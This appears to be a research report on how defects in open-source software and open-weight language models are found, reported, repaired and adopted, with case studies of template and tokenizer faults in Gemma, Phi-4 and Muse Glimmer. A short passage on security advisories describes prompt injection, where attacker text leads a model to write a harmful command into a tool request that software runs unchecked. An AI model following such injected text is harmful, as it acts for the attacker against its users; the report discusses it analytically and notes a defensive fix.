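### From a fixed version to the projects that use it

A fixed package helps a project only once the project adopts it. Liu and colleagues found 100 accepted changes that addressed vulnerabilities in the 52 projects, and 79 of them updated a package. The median update came 11 days after the fixed version appeared, and the slowest took 502 days.

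All 100 security changes came from nine projects, so the 11-day figure covers only those nine. If the other 43 all needed an update and never made one, the typical project never updated. But some may have updated without mentioning security, and others may be research code that nobody maintains. The number of security changes also rose steeply with a project's popularity, so the 11-day figure may mostly reflect a few very popular projects.

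The projects' lists of required packages are another sign of slow adoption. Of 33 projects with such a list, 25 allowed at least one package version with a known vulnerability. Those 25 weren't necessarily running vulnerable code, because a list that accepts any version of a package from 4.0 upwards may allow old, vulnerable versions, but a new installation will normally fetch the latest one. Lists that name an exact version are clearer evidence, because everyone who follows them gets that version. Nearly 20% of those exact versions were vulnerable.

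Participants at the summit gave some reasons why teams delay updates. Scanning tools produce so many warnings that developers struggle to tell which ones matter, and a team that skips a patch can usually keep working as before. Some teams also wait as a precaution. The package manager pnpm has a setting that holds back new releases for a chosen period, so that other users encounter a bad release first. This only works if some of those users update early enough to find the problem.

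### Security advisories for language-model software

*LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues, 2026) examines 295 GitHub security advisories, published between January 2025 and January 2026, that mention language models, AI companies or related tools. The most common weaknesses were familiar ones, such as flaws that let an attacker run code or commands and unsafe loading of untrusted data. The researchers found no new kind of coding error specific to language models.

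Shifat and colleagues counted 237 resolved and 59 unresolved entries across six package registries, so about 80% had a fix when they collected the data. The share was 81% for Python packages but 55% for Go packages, of which there were only 22. These figures don't show how long repairs took, which they leave to future work. An advisory from February 2025 had almost a year to be resolved, while one from January 2026 may have had only days.

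They also read 100 of the advisories closely and sorted them using a list of risks specific to language-model applications. Eighteen involved prompt injection. In a typical case, an attacker's text leads the model to put a harmful command into a request to a tool, and the software runs the command without checking it. A developer can fix this by restricting which commands the software will run. The model would still write the harmful command given the same text, but the software would not run it.

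None of the 100 advisories fell into the category for misinformation. Shifat and colleagues caution that this may reflect what people report, and they are probably right. A GitHub advisory names a package, the affected versions and the fixed version. Someone who finds that a model gives bad medical advice has no obvious package to name, and there may never be a fixed version.

Both studies are about the code around models. Liu and colleagues discuss a vulnerability in PyTorch, a library that many developers use to load and run models. A function that people thought was safe could run an attacker's code when it loaded a malicious weight file. The PyTorch developers could fix it for everyone who installed the next version, without changing any model's weights. The 25-day and 11-day medians are useful evidence about defects like this one, but they can't be used to estimate how quickly anyone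 corrects a model's behaviour.

### What changes in a model after release

Hugging Face keeps a history of the files in each model's repository, much as GitHub does for code. Castaño, Cabañas and colleagues (2024), in *How do Machine Learning Models Change?*, analysed about 380,000 models and more than 2.5 million commits, which are recorded sets of changes. Their data runs to November 2023. These were some of the files that developers edited most often:

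| File | What it holds | Edits |
|---|---|---|
| .gitattributes | Settings for storing large files | 381,570 |
| README.md | The model card | 224,789 |
| config.json | The model's architecture and settings | 184,631 |
| pytorch_model.bin | Weights | 137,669 |
| tokenizer_config.json | Tokenizer settings | 137,196 |

Models average about one edit to .gitattributes each, which suggests that the counts include each file's first upload. If so, many of the 137,669 edits to weights are original releases.

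Ajibode, Bangash and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face*, counted changes for 52,227 language models in March 2024. Weight files made up 40.9% of the changes and documentation 10.7%. In the first study, the model card changed more often than the weights, but the two results are not directly comparable. The table above counts only one weight file, while Ajibode and colleagues counted weights in every format. Developers also split large models into many files. Uploading a new version of a model stored in 30 pieces adds 30 changes to the weights but at most one to the model card.

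First uploads probably inflate these counts too. Ajibode and colleagues found 524,419 changes to weight files, an average of about 12 for each model that had any. This means more than 80% of the models had at least one such change, which would be surprising if the count covered only changes after release. Neither study gives a reliable figure for how often developers replace the weights of a finished model.

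Castaño and colleagues found that the type of change depends on timing. When more than a week had passed since the previous commit, 40% of commits changed the documentation, a higher share than after shorter gaps. Commits that changed how a model was trained tended to come in quick succession. This could mean developers train and upload a model in a burst of work, then return mainly to edit the model card.

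### Versions that users can identify

Software version numbers often indicate what kind of change to expect. Under a common convention, a move from 2.3.0 to 2.3.1 means the developers fixed bugs without changing how the program works. Of the 52,227 language models that Ajibode and colleagues studied, only 3,471 (6.6%) had a version in their name. About two thirds of those used a whole number such as v2, and the rest used a decimal such as v1.1. The study found no significant difference between the kinds of change in the two groups, so a user can't assume that v1.1 is v1 with bugs fixed.

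Developers can also tag a commit to mark it as a release. Castaño and colleagues found tagged releases for only about 550 of the 380,000 models, roughly one in 700. For the others, an earlier version may still exist in the commit history, but users have to work out which commit contains it. Many developers put each new version in a separate repository instead. The old repository then looks unchanged, and people who downloaded from it may never learn that a newer version exists.

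Users rarely learn about repairs, even from tagged releases. The team studied more than 1,200 releases from 127 models and classed 1,044 of them as involving documentation, although a release could belong to several categories. They also compared the weights of successive releases for 27 models. Most of the differences were in the values of the weights, while the architecture stayed the same. This shows that some developers retrain models between releases, but not why.

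### Why a changed weight file may not be a repair

Ajibode and colleagues detected new weights by comparing file hashes. They assumed that a new hash meant a new version of the model, but acknowledge that the effect of new weights on the model's answers may vary.

Several routine jobs change the hash without repairing anything. A developer may convert the weights to SafeTensors, a safer file format, quantise them, split them into smaller files or upload the latest checkpoint from an unfinished training run. One commit that Castaño and colleagues list added a new weight file to a compressed copy of the chat model Vicuna, with the message "Safetensor added. Use this." A user can't tell from that message whether the model's answers will be any different.

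Fixing a model's packaging can also change the file's hash. The compressed files for Muse Glimmer hold the chat template and the weights together, so Meta's correction to the template produced a new 17-gigabyte file with the same weights. When a developer does retrain a model to remove a fault, the new weights may be in a new repository, so a search of the old repository's history would miss them.

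To show that a new version fixed a behaviour defect, a researcher would need a dated report of the defect, prompts that trigger it, and both the old and new weights. They would then run the prompts on both versions with the same settings. If the defect affected 5% of answers before and 1% after, they would need about 280 prompts on each version for an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. They would also have to check that the new training hadn't made something else worse.

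Commit messages are more helpful for packaging defects. Castaño and colleagues list one commit that added a setting to an image model so that it would work with another method of generating images, and another that made a version of the chat model ChatGLM raise an error if part of its software failed to load. A researcher could collect several hundred repairs like these and look up when each fault first appeared in the repository. The resulting repair times could be compared with those for software, at least for defects that somebody noticed.

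### Drift between GitHub and Hugging Face

Many developers keep a model's training code on GitHub and publish its weights on Hugging Face. In *On the synchronization between Hugging Face pre-trained language models and their upstream GitHub repository*, Ajibode, Bangash and colleagues (2025) compared activity on the two sites for 325 families of models. In the most common pattern, found in 39.4% of the families, the two histories overlapped little, and work often continued on one site after it had stopped on the other.

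For example, one developer created a Hugging Face repository for an Indonesian version of the language model BERT on 23 June 2020 and did not update it until 22 September. The model's GitHub repository received several updates in July and August, including corrections to model names and a new training script. Only a few of these updates later reached Hugging Face, so some of the information there stayed out of date.

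On average, activity on Hugging Face followed activity on GitHub by 15.82 days. The researchers measured only when changes happened on each site and did not trace individual changes from one to the other, so this figure is not the time a fix takes to reach users. A correction to the model card can be copied across in minutes, but a correction to the training code has no effect on the published weights until someone retrains the model, which may never happen.

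### Reporting a fault in Llama Guard 4

Suppose a company finds that Llama Guard 4 regularly misses a type of self-harm message in French. In the model card, Meta invites users to report problems and promises to consider them for future versions. The company could send Meta the missed messages, and Meta could add similar examples to its training data, train a new version and test it. The company would then have to replace its copy and test the new version in its own product.

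Meta has promised to consider such reports, but not to repair faults by a certain date. It released the four main versions of Llama Guard three to nine months apart, but had apparently not replaced Llama Guard 4 after 16 months. A user who reported a fault soon after Llama Guard 4's release could therefore have waited more than a year without getting new weights.

A new version might not fix a reported defect. Llama Guard 4's recall outside English was slightly lower than its predecessor's, so a user who had reported harmful messages it missed in French might have waited nine months for a version that was no better at catching them.

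In the meantime, the company could protect its own users within a day by lowering its threshold, rewriting the category description or adding examples to the prompt, but other companies would still have the original fault. With OpenSSL, the team's fix was available to all users at once, and they only had to install it.

### The four stages compared

In the table below, "measured" means researchers have timed or counted something at that stage, even if only for part of it. "Inferred" means the entry follows from how developers make and distribute the files, or from related evidence. The software column includes packages that load models, such as PyTorch, so the packaging column covers only the files published with a model.

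| Stage | Open-source software | Packaging defects | Behaviour defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | **Measured:** median of 39 months to disclosure for Python packages and 56 months for those used by language-model projects | **Inferred:** fast if the fault stops the model from running, slower if it only makes answers worse | **Unknown:** common faults may surface quickly, but nobody has a typical time |
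| Report | **Inferred:** often private, since developers fixed 69% of vulnerabilities before disclosure | **Inferred:** easy when the repository is active, harder when a copy has no documented parent | **Unknown:** few public records link a report to a model version |
| Repair | **Measured:** 28% fixed after disclosure, with a median delay of 25 days; 3% not fixed | **Inferred:** often fast, because people can read and edit the files | **Inferred:** usually slow, because it takes more training and may wait for the next version |
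| Adoption | **Measured:** median of 11 days after a fix, but only for updates in nine of 52 projects | **Unknown:** every copy and derivative model needs its own correction | **Unknown:** users must download new weights and may have to repeat their fine-tuning |

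## Case reports of defects found after release

Meta corrected a faulty chat template in Muse Glimmer within three days of the model's release. A fault in the settings of Microsoft's Phi-4 lasted about 17 months before Microsoft proposed a correction. Nobody has measured repair times for packaging defects across many models, so individual cases like these are the best evidence available.

### Muse Glimmer

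Meta released Muse Glimmer on 10 August 2026, according to *Muse Glimmer 30B*, a listing by EmpirioLabs, which hosts the model. llama.cpp's maintainers added support for the model the same day, and earlier releases of llama.cpp cannot load its files. By 13 August Meta had added a notice to the model card saying that earlier compressed files contained a faulty template and that users should download them again.

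This template could add a request for heavy reasoning to a prompt that asked for light reasoning. A user might have got slower answers or, if the extra reasoning used up the working memory, no answer. Someone testing the model that week could easily have recorded a lower score without suspecting the template.

Meta doesn't say who found the fault or how. It could have been an outsider, since Meta takes bug reports through its Hugging Face page. Unsloth also worked with Meta and Hugging Face on the llama.cpp support, according to Unsloth's guide to the model. But a Meta engineer could just as easily have noticed the fault, so the case isn't evidence that outside scrutiny works. There is also no dated report to show how the three days were split between discovery, reporting and repair.

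Meta's correction changed only Meta's own files. Unsloth had published its compressed version by 11 August, and bartowski, another account that republishes models, had published one by 12 August. It is unclear whether either copy contained the faulty template. In November, Unsloth's guide still had no warning about the fault.

Meta advised users to download the files again, which meant transferring a lot of data to replace one short script. Users could presumably have kept the old weights and loaded the corrected template from a separate file, using a llama.cpp option mentioned in the card. Meta's advice was simpler and harder to get wrong, but people with slow connections had a reason to ignore it.

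### Gemma

Google released its first Gemma models in February 2024. On 6 March, Daniel and Michael Han (2024), the brothers behind Unsloth, published *Fixing All Gemma Bugs*, which listed eight problems they had found over the previous week. They started looking because of discrepancies in the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text.

Two of the eight, a typo in Google's technical report and a reminder to put a particular marker at the start of each text, were not coding errors. The other six concerned small numerical differences in the calculations software performs to run the model.

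One of these defects affected long texts. A language model needs the position of each token, and Keras, a software library, stored the positions in a compact number format called bfloat16. This format can represent every whole number up to 256, but just below 8,192 it can represent only multiples of 32. Positions 8,190 and 8,191 therefore both became 8,192. The same rounding would have given the last 16 tokens of an 8,192-token text the same position, and the model would have had trouble distinguishing their order. A developer who tested only short prompts would not have noticed the problem.

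Another error arose because Google had trained Gemma with an approximate version of a formula called GELU, but some programs ran the model with the exact version. Han (2024), in *Fixing bugs in Gemma, Llama & Phi-3*, explains that the exact formula is the wrong one for these weights. Checking those programs against the textbook definition of GELU would not have revealed the error.

The Hans settled several of these questions by comparing the programs with Google DeepMind's own code. With the weights, they could run the model and see that something was wrong, but they needed the published code to know which version of a calculation was correct. This supports the Open Source Initiative's complaint that weights alone give outsiders too little to work from.

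Fixes reached users at different times. When the Hans published their list, Hugging Face's transformers library already had the fix for one of the position errors, but the GELU fix was still waiting for approval. Unsloth's own notebooks had all the fixes. Daniel Han later wrote on Reddit that transformers had them too, and that Keras, Google's PyTorch version and the serving program vLLM "should have gotten the fix". A user quoted his post in a Hugging Face discussion called *Dont download, google scuttled this model*. The title suggests that some users give up on a model when at least part of the problem is in the software that runs it.

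Because these faults were in libraries, most people only had to upgrade the software and could keep their existing weights. But anyone who had already fine-tuned Gemma with the faulty versions ended up with weights adapted to the wrong calculations, and upgrading the library would not retrain them.

### Phi-4

Microsoft put Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model, on Hugging Face in early January 2025. On 10 January, Daniel and Michael Han reported errors in the model's tokenizer, fine-tuning settings and chat template in *Phi-4 Finetuning + Bug Fixes* (2025). Daniel Han had noticed the first error while trying out the model, when an answer ended with an extra marker. When he read the code, he recognised the fine-tuning error from his work on earlier models.

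Willison (2025), in *Phi-4 Bug Fixes by Unsloth*, wrote on 11 January that the report explained the odd endings he had seen in his own experiments a few days earlier. This is roughly how Linus's law is supposed to work: many people run into a problem, and one of them happens to know the cause.

Phi-4's tokenizer used the same marker to start a text, end it and pad it. Padding is filler that makes training examples the same length. The Hans argued that the model should end its messages with a different marker, and that the wrong setting could make answers finish with both. The shared marker was a bigger problem for fine-tuning. Training software ignores padding when it calculates what the model should learn, so it also ignores an end marker that doubles as padding, and the fine-tuned model may never learn to stop. The template also wrongly added the opening of the assistant's reply to every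 conversation, even when the serving software had not asked for it.

The Hans' evidence that their fixes improved the model's answers was fairly thin: reports from Reddit users and a public leaderboard on which their version matched or beat Microsoft's. They had also converted the model to the architecture of Meta's Llama models, so the effects of the fixes and the conversion can't be separated in the leaderboard results. The errors were much easier to confirm, because anyone could inspect the files.

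Microsoft considered the changes in a pull request titled *Suggested tokenizer changes by Unsloth.ai*. A pull request is a proposed edit that people can discuss before a repository's owner accepts it. The user gugarosa, who posts there for Microsoft, ran extra tests to make sure the model lost no ability. Another user asked whether changing the markers might make the model stop too early or become incoherent. In mid-January gugarosa replied that Microsoft was testing for this, which was partly why the change was taking time.

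Microsoft accepted the changes in early February. In *Request to fix bugs quicker next time*, a user thanked the company but complained that this had taken almost a month, even though Unsloth had publicised the errors widely. The user expected that many people now had a faulty copy and would never update it.

Some copies of Phi-4 got the fix before the original did. The day after Microsoft accepted the changes, eleius, in *Update*, asked the maintainer of a compressed version whether those files needed updating. The maintainer had already made all the changes except the padding one, which matters only for training. Another developer, who had published a version with its refusals removed, corrected it after a user asked in *Unsloth Tokenizer Bug Fizes*, but said they hadn't yet had a chance to verify the correction.

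### How the Phi-4 repair caused another fault

In July 2026 gugarosa proposed undoing part of the repair. Phi-4 has a settings file that lists the markers at which software should stop generating text. The file had listed two markers, and Microsoft removed one of them in the 2025 pull request. But the model ends many of its short answers with the removed marker, so the software doesn't stop there and adds unrelated text until it reaches the length limit.

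Microsoft demonstrated this with the sentence "The capital of France is Paris." After it, Phi-4 gives the unlisted marker a probability of 0.72 and the listed one 0.27. Software set to pick the most likely token will therefore always miss the end of this answer. A product that allows 1,000 tokens per reply could generate all 1,000 for an answer that needs fewer than ten. The fault appeared in two versions of transformers and two of vLLM, and restoring the unlisted marker fixed it.

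By then the fault had been in the official files for about 17 months. Users had noticed it, since the proposal quotes a complaint about random tokens, but the proposal doesn't give the date of the first complaint. The change was apparently still awaiting approval on 19 July, when Microsoft's repository listed it as an open proposal.

Microsoft had been warned about this kind of problem. In the January 2025 discussion, gugarosa acknowledged that the model's earlier training had included the old marker and that this could cause trouble. The tests that followed evidently missed the fault, possibly because the answers were correct up to the point where they should have ended, so a benchmark that checks only the start of a reply would have scored them as correct. A developer could have caught the fault by asking ten short questions and checking the length of the replies. A guard model would not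 have caught it, because unrelated text usually doesn't violate a safety policy.

The case also suggests that packaging defects differ from ordinary software bugs, because reading the file may not reveal them. Anyone could read Phi-4's settings file, but a list with one stop marker looks reasonable. It was wrong only because of what the weights had learned, which a reviewer could discover only by running the model. The GELU error in Gemma was similar. Reviewers can still repair such files far more easily than they can repair weights, but they need to test each repair with the model, and so does anyone who copies it into a derivative.

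### Repairs to gpt-oss, Gemma 4 and Qwen templates

Template repairs appear to be common, but many leave too little information to work out how long they took. Matthew Carrigan of Hugging Face helped to replace 133 lines of the template in OpenAI's gpt-oss repository with 67, in a change titled *Chat template cleanups + latest fixes*. This is a clear example of an outsider repairing an upstream developer's file. But the title covers tidying as well as fixes, and the change doesn't show who found the faults or how they affected answers.

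Google has fixed Gemma 4's chat template several times. A list of changes kept by Palo Alto Networks, a security company, includes separate fixes for missing values, tool calls and images returned by tools. Templates now have to handle all of these as well as plain conversation, so they can fail in more ways than a simple chatbot's template.

An outsider, froggeric, maintains *Qwen Fixed Chat Templates*, which replaces the official chat templates for three generations of Qwen models with a single template. Froggeric claims that it corrects errors in the official templates that waste tokens and make agents stall. It had reached version 22.3 by August 2026, and the many versions could reflect careful maintenance or the difficulty of the work.

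The replacement template may also have had faults. By May 2026, a user called theliphant had reported that after an update the model stopped at random and printed its tool calls as ordinary text. theliphant was running a compressed copy of the model with compressed working memory, so the template may not have been the cause. An unofficial template lets people try a fix without waiting for Qwen, but they then depend on one volunteer's testing, and users of the official files benefit only if Qwen adopts the changes.

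All of these repairs changed text files or software, not the weights, so they do not show how long a developer takes to correct a behaviour defect in an open-weight model. Researchers reported a weakness in one guard model, the first Prompt Guard, and Meta now tells developers to move to Llama Prompt Guard 2.

### Comparing the intervals

| Defect | Release to public report | Repair | Existing copies |
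|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Glimmer template, 2026 | No dated report | Within three days of release | Meta told users to download the files again |
| Gemma calculations, 2024 | About two weeks | One fix was out by the day of the report and another was pending | Upgrading a library was enough, except for models already fine-tuned |
| Phi-4 tokenizer and template, 2025 | A few days | Almost a month after the report | One compressed copy had most of the fixes before Microsoft; one derivative got them after a request |
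| Phi-4 stop marker, 2025–2026 | Unknown, at most 17 months | Microsoft proposed a fix after about 17 months | Copies made from the 2025 files may have the fault |

For the stop marker, the clock starts in February 2025, when Microsoft introduced the fault.

Phi-4's first repair took about a month, close to the 25-day median for software vulnerabilities that developers fix after disclosure. This is a single case, and the software figure covers security flaws, which developers have more reason to treat as urgent. Microsoft spent at least part of the month testing. Faulty copies spread in the meantime, as the user who complained had pointed out. But the stop-marker fault suggests that Microsoft's caution was sensible and that its tests were too narrow, so a quicker repair with fewer tests would probably have had the same fault.

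None of these cases includes a count of users who installed the fix. The Phi-4 discussions show two maintainers who updated their copies, and both were answering people who had asked. Maintainers who never heard about the fault would not appear in such discussions.

### Why these cases can't give a detection rate

A detection rate is the number of defects found divided by the number that exist, and case reports give only part of the first number. If outsiders found five serious packaging defects in models released in a given year, the rate would be 50% if there were ten such defects in total and 5% if there were 100, but the case reports would be the same.

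The intervals between release and discovery are also likely to be too short, because case reports leave out slow-to-find defects that nobody has found yet. Suppose 50 defects each take a week to find and another 50 take two years. A researcher who collects cases one year after release will see only the first 50 and calculate an average of one week, when the average for all 100 is just over a year.

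Phi-4 is an example of how a list of repaired defects can be incomplete. In June 2026 its history would have looked like a success, because outsiders had found the known errors in days and the developer had fixed them in a month. The list would not have included the stop-marker fault, which was already 16 months old. Other faults in Phi-4, or in Muse Glimmer, could be missing from the list today for the same reason.

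The same two brothers reported the errors in both Gemma and Phi-4. They maintain fine-tuning software, so they run new models early and notice when training goes wrong, and publicising a fix brings attention to their product. They have much less reason to check whether a model refuses dangerous requests in Thai, or to examine a fine-tune that 12 people have downloaded. Two people with the right experience found more than the many ordinary users did, which makes it harder to generalise from these cases to models that such people don't examine.

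A researcher could estimate a detection rate by sampling models rather than known defects. They might choose 200 repositories at random, run the same checks on each, and only then look for existing reports. One check might be whether the model stops after a short answer. If 40 models had a fault and users had already reported ten of them, the estimated detection rate would be 25%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 14% to 40%. The estimate would cover only faults the checks can reveal. Checks for stop markers and templates would be easy to automate, but checks for behaviour defects would need hundreds of prompts per model and someone to judge the answers.
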